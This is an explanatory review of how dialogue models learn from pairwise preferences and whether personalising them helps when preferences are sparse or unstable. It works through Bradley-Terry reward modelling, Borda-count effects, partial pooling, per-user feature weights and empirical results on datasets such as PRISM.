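# Generalisation and personalisation in dialogue models when users' preferences are unstable

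## How dialogue models learn from preferences, and where personalisation enters

A dialogue model, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a language model trained to answer people in conversation. Much of what users like or dislike in the answers, such as their length, warmth and level of technical detail, comes from having people compare answers and training the model towards the ones they pick. But different people pick different answers. A developer can hold every answer to one shared standard, or can personalise, which means changing the answers according to what the system knows or infers about each user.

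Personalising a dialogue model is not always an obvious improvement, because people often don't have fixed preferences. The same person may choose differently next week because their situation or something in their life has changed, because they never had a view to begin with, or because the assistant has nudged them. The term "volatile preferences" covers all of these cases, which make it hard to know what a personalised system should be trained to match.

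### From choices to a score

Training starts from a base model, which can only continue text. In an example from Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the base version of Llama 3.1 is given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produces George W. Bush's name, then continues with executive orders and stray web text. Tülu 3, a fully trained model of the same size, answers in two sentences and stops.

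Developers first train the base model on example conversations, which teaches it the question-and-answer format. Then they collect pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and chooses the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), points out that comparisons are popular because judging two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. In one of its examples, somebody asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the person prefers that answer.

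The comparisons go into a reward model, which is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that puts out a single number. Call that number r(A) for answer A. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any gap between scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps. Developers train the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the whole dataset.

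Finally, the dialogue model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score, with a strength usually written τ, for drifting away from the starting model. The reward model only approximates what people like, so training the dialogue model too hard to maximise its score produces high-scoring answers that read badly. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the dialogue model directly on the comparisons, but it keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption.

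Lambert describes preference training as now one stage among several, alongside training on examples and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Preference training mainly teaches style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and people probably differ most on these.

Yet the formula has no term for the person choosing. As Liu and colleagues note, it assumes that everyone who supplies comparisons shares one preference mechanism, and developers normally fit one score for everybody. A practical reason is that human comparisons are expensive. Lambert puts one of the smaller contracts at about $500,000.

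Training a model on a single preference score can turn a modest majority among people into near-unanimity in the model's answers. In an example from *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026), 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. Bradley-Terry converts this split into a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the mathematical optimum of the training step, the model's original odds of giving the direct answer are multiplied by e^(0.41/τ). If the two answers started out equally likely, the trained model gives the direct answer about 98% of the time when τ is 0.1, and 60% of the time when τ is 1. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the direction of the effect is clear enough.

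The same gap of 0.41 would also result if there were no factions and each person chose the direct answer six times in ten. Pooled comparisons cannot distinguish these two cases. Personalisation could give the 40% the answers they prefer if the factions exist, but otherwise there may be nothing lasting to learn about any individual.

Some researchers add a reliability number β for each person, which makes the formula σ(β(r(A) − r(B))). This lets some people's choices be noisier than others', but everybody still shares the same r, so someone with the opposite taste looks like a careless member of the majority. Liu and colleagues therefore decide before modelling whether to estimate an average preference, a subgroup's or an individual's.

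### Two senses of generalisation

"Generalisation" can mean serving all users with one model or, as in statistics, predicting well on cases outside the training data. For a dialogue model, those cases are new users and new requests. Both shared and personalised models need to predict well on new cases. A personalised model has to guess what a new user wants, and what a known user wants from a request they have never made.

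An experiment from before the current generation of models shows that a dialogue model's ability to generalise can differ from its ability to personalise. In *Coffee With a Hint of Data*, Irfan, Hellou and Belpaeme (2021) built the Barista datasets, which contain simulated conversations between customers and a robot that takes coffee orders. In the generic version, the robot takes every customer through the same steps. In the personalised version, it recognises returning customers and suggests their usual order. This version also includes realistic problems, in which the robot mistakes one customer for another, recalls the wrong order, or meets a customer who wants something different this time. In the tasks about changed preferences, that last problem occurs with a probability of one half.

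The best neural network at the time was nearly perfect on the generic conversations. On the personalised ones, no model reached 90% correct replies, even with 10,000 training conversations and the customer's usual order given at the start. The main reason was that all but one of the models could only produce customer names that had appeared in training. The experiment is therefore informative about prediction for new users, but it didn't test whether customers want a robot that remembers them. Irfan and colleagues suggested combining a general memory with a personal one and learning how much weight to give each. Current methods for learning from few answers still use this idea.

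They handled changed preferences with a simple rule that the correct suggestion was always the customer's most frequent order, or the most recent one in a tie. A customer with ten espressos on record who switched to tea would therefore still be offered espresso until the tenth tea. Today's models can copy an unfamiliar name or order from their prompt, so the difficulty has moved from repeating what a user once said to judging whether it still applies.

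### Where personalisation can enter

*A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents personalisation by adding the user as a third input to the reward, so the score depends on the prompt, the answer and the user. A developer can personalise a model through its weights, the reward model, the choice among candidate answers, or the prompt and stored memory. These methods differ a lot in cost, and even more in how quickly they can adapt when a user changes their mind.

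Personalising a large model's weights usually means giving each user an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that modifies a frozen shared model, rather than a full copy of the model. The common type is LoRA. In *SPRInG* (2026), an adapter takes 6.2 to 12.3 megabytes, depending on numerical precision, but the total grows with the number of users. *User as Engram* (2026) puts it at 14.2 terabytes for a million users, against about 100 gigabytes for much smaller edits that hold facts about each user. Sharing most of the added capacity between users also reduces storage. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) projects about 151 megabytes in total for 1,024 users under such a design, and 18 to 22 gigabytes under two designs that keep a large module for each person.

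Retraining is the bigger obstacle. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, measured 59 milliseconds per training example for a small model with 4 billion parameters on one high-end graphics processor. At that rate, training on a thousand examples takes about a minute for one user, but doing the same for a million users would occupy the processor for nearly two years. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) also found that adapter training took much longer to incorporate new interactions than methods that compute a summary of the user in a single pass through a network. Adapters make sense for lasting traits and for users with a lot of data, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion about training-based methods in general.

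A personal reward model can be smaller than the dialogue model and so faster to update. Zhang and He measured 19 milliseconds per example. It affects what the user sees only when the developer uses it to train the dialogue model or to select answers. Its weakness is that each user provides little data. On a task of writing product reviews in a user's style, the scores from reward models trained on one user each correlated slightly better with answer quality, on average, than those from a pooled model (0.43 against 0.40). For a quarter of the users, though, the personal model was useless because it gave every answer nearly the same score. The pooled model did not have this problem with any of them.

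Personalisation can enter when the dialogue model drafts several answers and a personal reward model picks one. Scoring a draft took Zhang and He 2.3 milliseconds and writing one took about 1.5 seconds, so writing the drafts takes almost all the time. Even with a perfect selector, the gain grows only with the square root of ln N, where N is the number of drafts, so going from 5 drafts to 30 gives roughly 45% more improvement for six times the writing. Ordinary reward models did little better than picking at random, but a version that also learned how uncertain its scores were captured between 51% and 84% of the possible gain at 30 drafts. These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The tests used the 20 or 30 users with the longest histories, and they measured quality by word overlap with what the user had really written, which rewards imitating the user's style and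 is not quite the same as satisfying the user. When a user's preferences change, this method adapts only as fast as someone updates the reward model.

**The prompt and stored memory.** The system can also store notes or past conversations and add the relevant ones to each prompt, as ChatGPT's memory does. This requires no training, and the store in *SPRInG* takes about 0.3 megabytes per user. However, it makes every prompt longer and relies on a search step to find the right notes. Gârbacea adds that limited prompt length forces systems to summarise long histories, losing detail, and that prompts change surface style more easily than patterns of reasoning. Gârbacea suggests combining the methods, using prompts for the immediate context and training for stable preferences. This requires knowing which preferences are stable. When nobody knows, the prompt seems safer, because deleting a stored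 line takes effect at the next answer, while an adapter keeps an outdated preference until someone retrains it.

### How finely to fit

Wherever personalisation enters, the developer must also decide whether to fit the model to everyone, a group, a person, or a person in a particular situation. If the question is about a drug, for example, everyone should get correct facts, but doctors as a group may want technical detail that patients don't. One particular doctor may like short answers, and may want one during a ward round but a long answer while preparing a lecture. Xie and colleagues explain that developers often stop at groups because a single user's interactions are frequently too few to learn from. They also describe temporary groups, such as people using a therapy chatbot, who may all want it to behave like a therapist however else they differ.

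Preference data quickly become sparse as the focus narrows from a population to one person, even in a dataset designed for studying individuals. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, including samples matched to the British and American censuses. Participants first completed a survey about themselves and how they thought a language model should behave, then each held about six conversations with a pool of 21 models. Two conversations were on any topic they liked, two on something that mattered to their values and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the top-rated model. The data were collected entirely in English in November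 and December 2023, and the sample leans White, Western and educated.

PRISM contains 68,371 rated answers, which is a lot for estimating what people like in general. But it works out to about 46 per person, or about 15 per person for each type of conversation. Fitting a model to one person's preferences in one type of conversation would therefore have to start from about 15 rated answers.

Participants largely agreed in the survey that factual accuracy matters, with average ratings for objective qualities like this between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed more about whether a model should reflect their own values, and those ratings varied widely around an average of 54. The qualities they said they wanted in the survey also correlated only weakly with the qualities they credited in the answers they chose minutes later. Kirk and colleagues suspect the particular conversations, the models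 or the task design may be responsible. Many participants may also have had no settled preference to report. The dataset isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because participants did the task once, in about 70 minutes, and nobody asked them to rate the same answers again a month later.

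## The argument for personalising, and what one shared model does well

The case for fitting a dialogue model to each user rests on five premises:

1. Users differ in what they want from an answer, and the differences are large enough to matter.
2. A system can learn how one user differs from the little that this user supplies.
3. What the system has learned still holds when the system uses it.
4. The preference is the user's own, and not a product of the system's earlier behaviour.
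5. The tailored answer is better for the user.

All five premises have to hold for the same preference. A preference for using one's native language probably satisfies all of them. A growing preference for being agreed with could satisfy the first three but not the last two. If premise 1 fails, the others hardly matter, because one shared model already gives everybody what they want.

### What pooling does to a 60/40 split

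Suppose that 60% of users prefer long answers, 40% prefer short ones, and each user follows their own preference nine times in ten. The overall rate at which people choose the long answer is then

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

The Bradley-Terry formula converts this rate into a score gap of ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32. For any individual, the gap is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, favouring either long or short answers. The pooled score therefore represents a mild preference for long answers that nobody in this population has.

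Optimisation then amplifies the mild lean towards the long answer, as it did with the direct and caveated answers earlier. The trained model gives the long answer about 96% of the time when τ is 0.1, and practically always when the penalty is weaker.

Users then receive the answer they would have chosen in 58% of cases. A system that knew each user's type would reach 90%. A system that guessed the type correctly with probability q would reach 0.1 + 0.8q, which beats the shared model only if q is above 0.6.

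A developer can't tell from pooled choices whether such types exist, but can find out by recording which choices came from the same person. Two choices by one person match 82% of the time if the types exist, and 51% of the time if every person chooses the long answer at the pooled rate. More generally, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the mix of types, while one is not. Matching choices in a single sitting wouldn't show that the preference lasts, though.

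### Pooled training as a vote

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooled Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count when raters differ in ways the reward model has no information about. The Borda count, an old voting rule, scores each answer by its average probability of beating the other candidates. With more than two candidates, the top-ranked answer may therefore not be the majority's favourite.

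In a simple example, a question has three possible answers: a long one, a medium one and a single line. The long answer is the favourite of 60% of users, followed by the medium one and then the single line. The other 40% like the medium answer best, then the single line, then the long answer. For simplicity, we assume that everyone always follows their ranking.

| Answer | Wins against long | Wins against medium | Wins against single line | Average |
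|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Single line | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The medium answer gets the highest score, although 60% of users would choose the long one over it. This happens because training adjusts each answer's score until the average win rate the formula predicts for it equals its average win rate in the data. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores must end up in the same order as the average win rates in the data.

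The result is exact only with unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over the candidates, and a score for each answer that can be set independently of the others. Real reward models compute every score from the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe constructed cases in which this restriction makes a model rank one answer above another that every rater prefers.

In the three-answer example, the pooled score produces a decent compromise, since 40% of users get their favourite and the rest get their second choice. Halpern and colleagues note the classic complaint that Borda favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. The result also depends on which answers are compared. Without the single-line answer, which nobody ranks first, the long answer wins. Language models often produce many near-copies of one answer, so chance in sampling can change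 which answer wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also gain by lying. If the 60% pretended to like the medium answer least, the long one would win.

Perhaps the most serious problem is that a comparison doesn't record how much the choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose that mentioning the grant takes one point of convenience from each of the 80% who are well off and gives twenty points of benefit to each of the other 20%. The average effect is a gain of 3.2 points, but 80% of the students would still prefer the answer that leaves the grant out.

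Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. But they found that if the hidden differences spread people's valuations in the same way for every answer, the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average benefit under fairly weak conditions. The two rankings can differ when a particular answer matters a great deal to a particular group.

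### The best case for personalising

Gârbacea argues from problems like these that training for an average user, who may not exist, leads to "preference mediocrity", and that developers should stop doing it. The argument is strongest for style. People need to vote on a law because they all have to live with it, but a chatbot can give one user short answers and another user long ones, so there seems to be no reason to choose one style by vote.

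The losses also accumulate. Suppose users split 60/40 on formality, on detail and on tone, and the three splits are independent. A model that follows the majority on each then suits only 22% of users on all three. Gârbacea adds that the few thousand people who supply the comparisons for models that serve billions are disproportionately English-speaking, Western and educated. The same users may therefore lose out each time.

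Hundreds of millions of people already seem content with shared models, which is an obvious objection to personalising them. Gârbacea replies that these people have never seen the personalised alternative, and that high average satisfaction can hide minorities who are badly served. Another objection is that preferences are unstable. Gârbacea argues that this calls for better models of the user rather than less personalisation, because some preferences, such as communication style and level of expertise, are fairly stable, while others, such as urgency, ought to vary.

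Much of this is persuasive, but the claim that minorities can gain without making the majority worse off holds only if the system correctly identifies each user's type. In the 60/40 example, a system that classifies each user correctly 80% of the time raises the overall share of preferred answers from 58% to 74%, but lowers it from 90% to 74% for users who like long answers. The reply about instability likewise holds only if a system can tell stable preferences from passing ones, which premises 2 and 3 have to establish. The complaint about who supplies the comparisons is partly a reason to recruit a wider range of people for a shared model.

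### How much users differ in the data

People choose different answers when the options differ enough. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four answers to each. For most prompts, two of the answers expressed opposite values, such as a religious and a secular outlook, and a third balanced the two. Preferences varied widely within every country. In English, 21 language models gave such similar answers that they matched only 41% of people's preference scores.

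The spread probably overstates lasting differences, because each person's position on a value is based on about seven choices, and people's positions would vary even if they chose at random. The distribution also has a single peak near the balanced answer, which a shared model could aim for. But the survey also revealed a flaw in older datasets, which is that people can't show a preference for an answer they never see. When a model generated four candidates in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained an answer with traditional values. Asking for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

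*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers to ordinary requests. Raters clearly diverged on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. On the remaining pairs they agreed, called a tie or differed only slightly. They had strong preferences in opposite directions on 11% and 15% of pairs. Length was the most common source of disagreement, contributing to 38% and 44% of the divided cases in a hand-checked sample, and formatting was also a frequent source. The scores from standard reward models barely reflected the disagreement. One model, which predicted ratings on a five-point scale, scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed and 1.34 points apart when they were sharply split.

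Disagreement between raters doesn't show that each rater has a consistent taste. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, looked for consistent tastes in 29,347 ratings from 1,396 people in the PRISM data. They estimated how strongly each feature of an answer affected a person's ratings, and separated the part of that effect that was stable for each person from the part that changed between conversations. The largest stable differences were in the weight people gave to length, which averaged 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people.

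If those weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer the shorter answer, other things being equal, which is far from a 60/40 split. A search of participants' written comments also found more of them explicitly asking for longer answers (24%) than for shorter ones (7%). However, the median answer was only 57 words, so the balance could be very different for today's much longer answers. A second estimation method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm that people's preferences about length differ in a stable way.

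These differences did little to help predict choices. A pooled model ordered 65.8% of new pairs correctly. Adding the best personal information that Chen and colleagues tried raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while using a more flexible pooled model raised it by 1.11 points.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, reached a similar result with a different method. They modelled each person's taste as a shared part plus a personal deviation, then deleted the deviations to see how much accuracy fell. On Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues built with deliberately diverse candidates, accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The dataset had a median of 225 pairs per person, so neither similar candidates nor a shortage of data easily explains the result. Including the deviations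 gave no reliable gain on PRISM either.

The method can find strong personal preferences. When Eldagla and colleagues planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They caution that the method could miss weaker preferences, or ones that the underlying reward model doesn't represent in a usable form.

Premise 1 therefore seems true, but in a weaker form than in the 60/40 example. People disagree on a substantial minority of requests, often about style, and some of them differ consistently on length. Evidence is lacking for large, consistent differences across requests in general. Personalisation could still be worth more than these accuracy figures imply, for two reasons. Accuracy counts every pair equally, so a large benefit to a few people, as in the Pell Grant case, barely changes it. Accuracy also measures how well a model predicts people's choices,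 which is different from producing answers they like. *PRISM-X* (2026) tested the latter with real users judging blind.

### What a shared model does well

The main advantage of a shared model is the amount of data behind it. Community Alignment, like PRISM, has a lot of data in total but little per person, with 233,319 comparisons overall and a median of 67 per participant. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, frame the choice between shared and individual models as a trade-off between bias and variance. Pooling people who differ gives an estimate that is wrong for each of them, while fitting each person separately gives an estimate that a few chance choices can distort.

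Whether the pooled rate or a person's own data gives the smaller error depends on how far that person's preference is from the average. If someone chooses the long answer 65% of the time and the pooled rate is 58%, using the pooled rate gives an error of 7 percentage points. Their own choices give a smaller typical error only after 47 comparisons between a long and a short answer. For someone who chooses the long answer 90% of the time, one or two comparisons are enough. Personal data helps quickly when tastes are strong and hardly at all when they are mild, which is why many methods use partial pooling, a weighted mix of the person's own data and everyone's average.

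Personalising a reward model can make it less accurate. Eldagla and colleagues tested an existing personalised method, LoRe, on the Community Alignment dataset. It fitted 99.5% of its training comparisons but got only 61% of new ones right, while the general reward model it started from got 64%. Their own shared component reached about 67%. It was just as accurate for 60 people whose data it had never seen, so a shared model can serve a new user from the first message. Adjusting it to each of these people with five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

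A shared model can also adapt its answers to each request. Chen and colleagues found that people in general put more weight on length when their prompts were longer or the topic was controversial. A shared model can learn such patterns from everyone's data, and it can follow instructions such as "keep it short". Some apparent differences between people come from differences in their requests.

A shared model is also easier to test. Ten features with two settings each give 1,024 combinations, and a developer who finds a fault in one can't assume that the others share it. Gârbacea accepts the value of common standards and proposes letting style and emphasis vary while accuracy and safety stay fixed. That narrows what can go wrong, but someone still has to check that changing the tone doesn't change the facts.

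A shared model can also help to identify the requests for which personalising might be useful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of a single number, with a wide range where people's judgements conflict. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The answers accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores when the two sets were separate, but only 53% when they were combined, which revealed the hidden conflict. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used a similar method to distinguish pairs of answers that divided raters from pairs on which they agreed, and it did so clearly better than standard reward models. A developer could keep the shared answer wherever the range is narrow and collect personal data only for the other requests.

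## Learning one person's preferences from a few answers

Even if users differ in lasting ways, a system has to learn those differences from very little evidence, because every comparison requires the user to read two answers and judge between them (*PerSPL*, 2026). Premise 2 holds if learning from a handful of comparisons works better than treating the user as average.

### How much weight a few answers deserve

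Suppose one number describes how much longer than average a person likes answers to be. The true number varies between people with variance T. Each answer a person gives reveals their number plus random noise with variance S, so the average of n answers contains noise with variance S/n. Partial pooling gives weight w to the user's own average and 1 − w to the population average. The expected squared error is then

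w² × S/n + (1 − w)² × T

The first term comes from noise in the user's answers, and the second from treating the user as more typical than they are. Raising w increases the first and reduces the second. The total is smallest when w × S/n = (1 − w) × T, which gives

w = nT / (nT + S)

The table works this out for T = 1 and S = 4. These values are illustrative and don't come from any dataset.

| Answers from the user | Weight on the user's own average | Error using only the population average | Error using only the user's answers | Error using the mix |
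|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

After one answer, an estimate based only on that answer has four times the error of one based only on other users, but combining the two is slightly more accurate than either. After four answers, the two estimates are equally accurate, and combining them halves the error.

If people don't differ, T is 0 and the user's answers get no weight, however many there are, while if answers contain no noise, S is 0 and a single answer gets full weight. Otherwise, S and T affect the weight only through the ratio S/T, which equals the number of answers at which the user's own average gets half the weight. When the noise and the differences between people are both normally distributed, no other way of combining the data has a smaller average error.

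The weak evidence for premise 1 suggests that T is small, which also makes premise 2 harder to satisfy. If T is 0.1 instead of 1, it takes 40 answers instead of four before the person's own answers get half the weight.

A developer can estimate both variances from earlier users who each gave several answers. The scatter within each person's answers gives S. The scatter between people's averages, minus the part due to noise, gives T. As with the types in the 60/40 example, this requires a record of who gave which answer.

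The formula is much older than language models. *PEBS* (2026) applies it to the people who rate answers for reward models, and traces it to statistical work from the 1970s and 1980s. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026), which deals with consumer purchases, argues that every method for estimating individual preferences from sparse data works this way, pulling the individual's estimate towards something shared, by an amount that depends on how much data there is. The methods for dialogue models differ mainly in what they pull the estimate towards.

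### A few numbers per user

A real answer has many qualities at once, and users usually indicate only which of two answers they prefer, so a system can't just average their responses. A common solution is to describe answers by a small set of features that all users share, and to learn only how much each user cares about each feature. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, call their version PReF. The score that user i gives an answer is

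r_i(answer) = λ_i1 × φ_1(answer) + … + λ_iJ × φ_J(answer)

A neural network computes the J features φ, and λ contains the user's weights on those features. Suppose the only features are brevity and formality. Answer A scores 2 on brevity and 1 on formality, while answer B scores 0 and 2. A user with weights of 1 on brevity and 0.5 on formality scores A higher by 1.5, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that they choose A 82% of the time. A user with weights of −0.5 on brevity and 0.5 on formality scores B higher by 1.5.

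The real features have no names because PReF learns them during training. It starts from a dataset in which several people judge the same pairs of answers, and arranges their choices in a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, splits the table into initial estimates of the features and the weights, which further training refines.

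When a new user arrives, PReF freezes the features and fits only the user's weights, using 10 to 20 comparisons that it selects to be informative. This is ordinary logistic regression, which is fast and reliable. The weights can steer the dialogue model as it writes, or select among its drafts, without retraining. More features can describe more tastes but need more answers to fit. With 40 answers per user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from using more than six features.

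The features have to come from data that distinguishes between people. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, showed this with a model of the same form. They invented raters who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs, and tested the model on 500 new raters. After ten examples from a rater, it predicted about 70% of that rater's choices. When they refitted the final layer of an ordinary shared reward model to the same ten examples, its predictions did not improve. Training on pooled choices had apparently not produced features that could express the differences between raters.

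Barreto and colleagues also put the ten examples into the prompts of Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which then predicted no better than chance. Both models are now old, and few people have strong preferences about adverbs, so this is weak evidence about what a current model can infer from a real user's choices.

Variational preference learning, an earlier method introduced by Poddar and colleagues in 2024, uses one network to convert a user's past choices into a short list of numbers, with a measure of uncertainty. The reward model takes this list as an extra input. In a comparison by Shenfeld and colleagues with simulated users, the method did about as well as PReF after five answers from each user. Its responses beat unpersonalised ones 80% of the time after ten answers and still 80% after twenty, while PReF improved from 83% to 85%.

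### Shared, separate or in between

Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with a single reward model shared by all users and with a separate model for each user. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF was 10–15% better than the shared model at predicting which of two responses the user would prefer. The separate models did badly and needed about 25 times as much data to match PReF. The partial pooling formula predicts this pattern when people differ a lot.

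In these tests, though, users differed a lot by design. In one dataset, language models played users, each with two assigned traits, such as a liking for concise answers. The other was PRISM, but its participants almost never judged the same pairs, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models supply the missing judgements. A simulated user applies a fixed taste fairly consistently, which makes T large and S small. Because the taste is fixed, the preference also still holds when the system uses it.

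They also ran a small study with 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons, from which PReF learned their weights, and then chose between a default GPT-4o answer and a personalised one on 15 more prompts. The volunteers preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). That is encouraging for so few comparisons, but the study didn't include a version adjusted to the volunteers' average taste. If most of them wanted more detail than GPT-4o gave by default, for example, making every answer more detailed could have produced part of the gain.

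### Learning where to start

Like many such methods, PReF penalises large weights, so its estimated weights for a user who has given few answers are near zero. This is a form of partial pooling, but it pulls the estimate towards no preferences rather than towards the typical user's preferences, which would be a better guess.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, learn the starting point instead. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, also uses shared features and personal weights, but every user begins with the same weights and the system adjusts them using that user's answers. Training rehearses this situation:

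1. Take a user from the training data and set aside most of their comparisons.
2. Begin from the shared starting weights and adjust them slightly to fit the remaining comparisons.
3. Measure how well the adjusted weights predict the comparisons set aside.
4. Change the starting weights and the features so that step 3 would have gone better, giving extra importance to users whom the model predicts badly.

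After many rounds, a small adjustment to the starting weights helps most people. If the preference were a single number, as in the derivation above, one adjustment would move the estimate part of the way from the population average to the user's own average. This is partial pooling again, but the weight on the user's average now depends on the size of the step.

The starting point affected accuracy. Meta Reward Modeling ordered 64.9% of new pairs correctly on PRISM. When Cai and colleagues kept the features but trained each user's weights independently, accuracy fell to 63.1%, below the 64.4% of a shared model.

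A single starting point works less well when users fall into distinct types, because the average across types may describe nobody. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) therefore starts each new user with a mixture of several typical preference patterns learned from earlier users. After each choice the user makes, the method shifts weight towards the patterns that predicted it well. It also reserves some probability for the possibility that the user fits no known pattern.

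A few answers can be enough to learn a person's preferences if users really fall into a few known types with strong preferences. In the 60/40 example, where users follow their own type's preference nine times in ten, someone who picks the short answer once has an 86% chance of being a short-answer type. Guessing each user's type from one such choice is right 90% of the time overall, which would raise the share of preferred answers from 58% to 82%.

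*PerSPL* uses each user's few comparisons to guess how that user would judge a large pool of other answers, then trains on both the comparisons and the guesses. This may make better use of the real comparisons, but it can't reveal a preference that they never showed.

### Results on real choices

Personalised models gain less over a shared model when real people make the choices. The table shows the percentage of held-out pairs that each model ordered correctly, averaged over users in the training data and new users.

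| Test | Who made the choices | Shared model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, PRISM | People | 64.4 | 64.9 |
| Cai and colleagues, summaries of Reddit posts | People | 67.8 | 68.8 |
| Lee and colleagues, PRISM | People | 60.1 | 61.8 |
| Lee and colleagues, PersonalLLM | Simulated users | 90.4 | 95.3 |

Cai and colleagues also report 65.3% on PRISM, but that version builds on a newer reward model than most of the methods they compared it with, so the table uses the version built on an older one. The other personalised methods they tested on PRISM scored between 61.5% and 64.4%, no better than the shared model. On the Reddit data, which has far more comparisons per person, several of the personalised methods slightly beat the shared model.

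The other two rows come from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026). Its method keeps a range of plausible preferences for each user instead of a single best guess. Each comparison yields an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty, and more certain estimates count for more. The method then compares the combined result with a set of shared patterns to obtain the user's weights. The range is therefore wide for a user with three comparisons, and also for a user with many comparisons that conflict.

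Their tests also show that personalisation can be less accurate than a shared model for new users. On PersonalLLM, with the most varied simulated users, PReF was right 94.4% of the time for users it had trained on but only 81.1% for new ones, compared with 90.5% for the shared model. Lee and colleagues attribute such failures to fitting each user in isolation and ignoring the uncertainty.

On PRISM, tracking uncertainty improved the predicted probabilities more than the accuracy. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 8.4 percentage points for the shared model to 2.7. This could be the more useful gain, because a system with reliable confidence estimates can fall back on the shared model's answer when its confidence is low.

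Small gains suggest that some of these methods may learn little about individuals. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tests this directly by giving each user the numbers that a method had fitted to somebody else, then measuring the word overlap between the texts the method selects and reference texts. The swap changed the overlap score, which runs from 0 to 1, by at most 0.0008 for every trained method, including PReF and variational preference learning. Word overlap is a crude measure and might miss a real difference in style. Still, if another person's numbers work as well as the user's own, any advantage over a shared model must come from something else, such as better features.

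Premise 2 seems to hold when tastes are strong and consistent, but it holds much less clearly for ordinary choices by real people. It is hard to judge how disappointing a gain of one percentage point is, because nobody has measured how well a perfect model of each person would score on PRISM. That score would be well below 100% if people would often contradict their own choices on a second attempt.

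### Whose answers the system learns from

All these methods depend on other people's choices, so it matters who those people are. Barreto and colleagues proved a bound on how far a model's error on its training data can differ from its error on the whole population. Part of the bound shrinks as each rater supplies more answers, but the part that reflects differences between raters shrinks only with more raters, because extra answers from the same people can't show how other people differ.

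For a fixed budget, the bound is lowest when as many raters as possible give one answer each. But Halpern and colleagues pointed out that one comparison per person isn't enough to work out the mix of types, so a more sensible reading is to collect several answers from each of many raters. The analysis also implies that if everyone agrees, allowing for personal differences generally requires more data.

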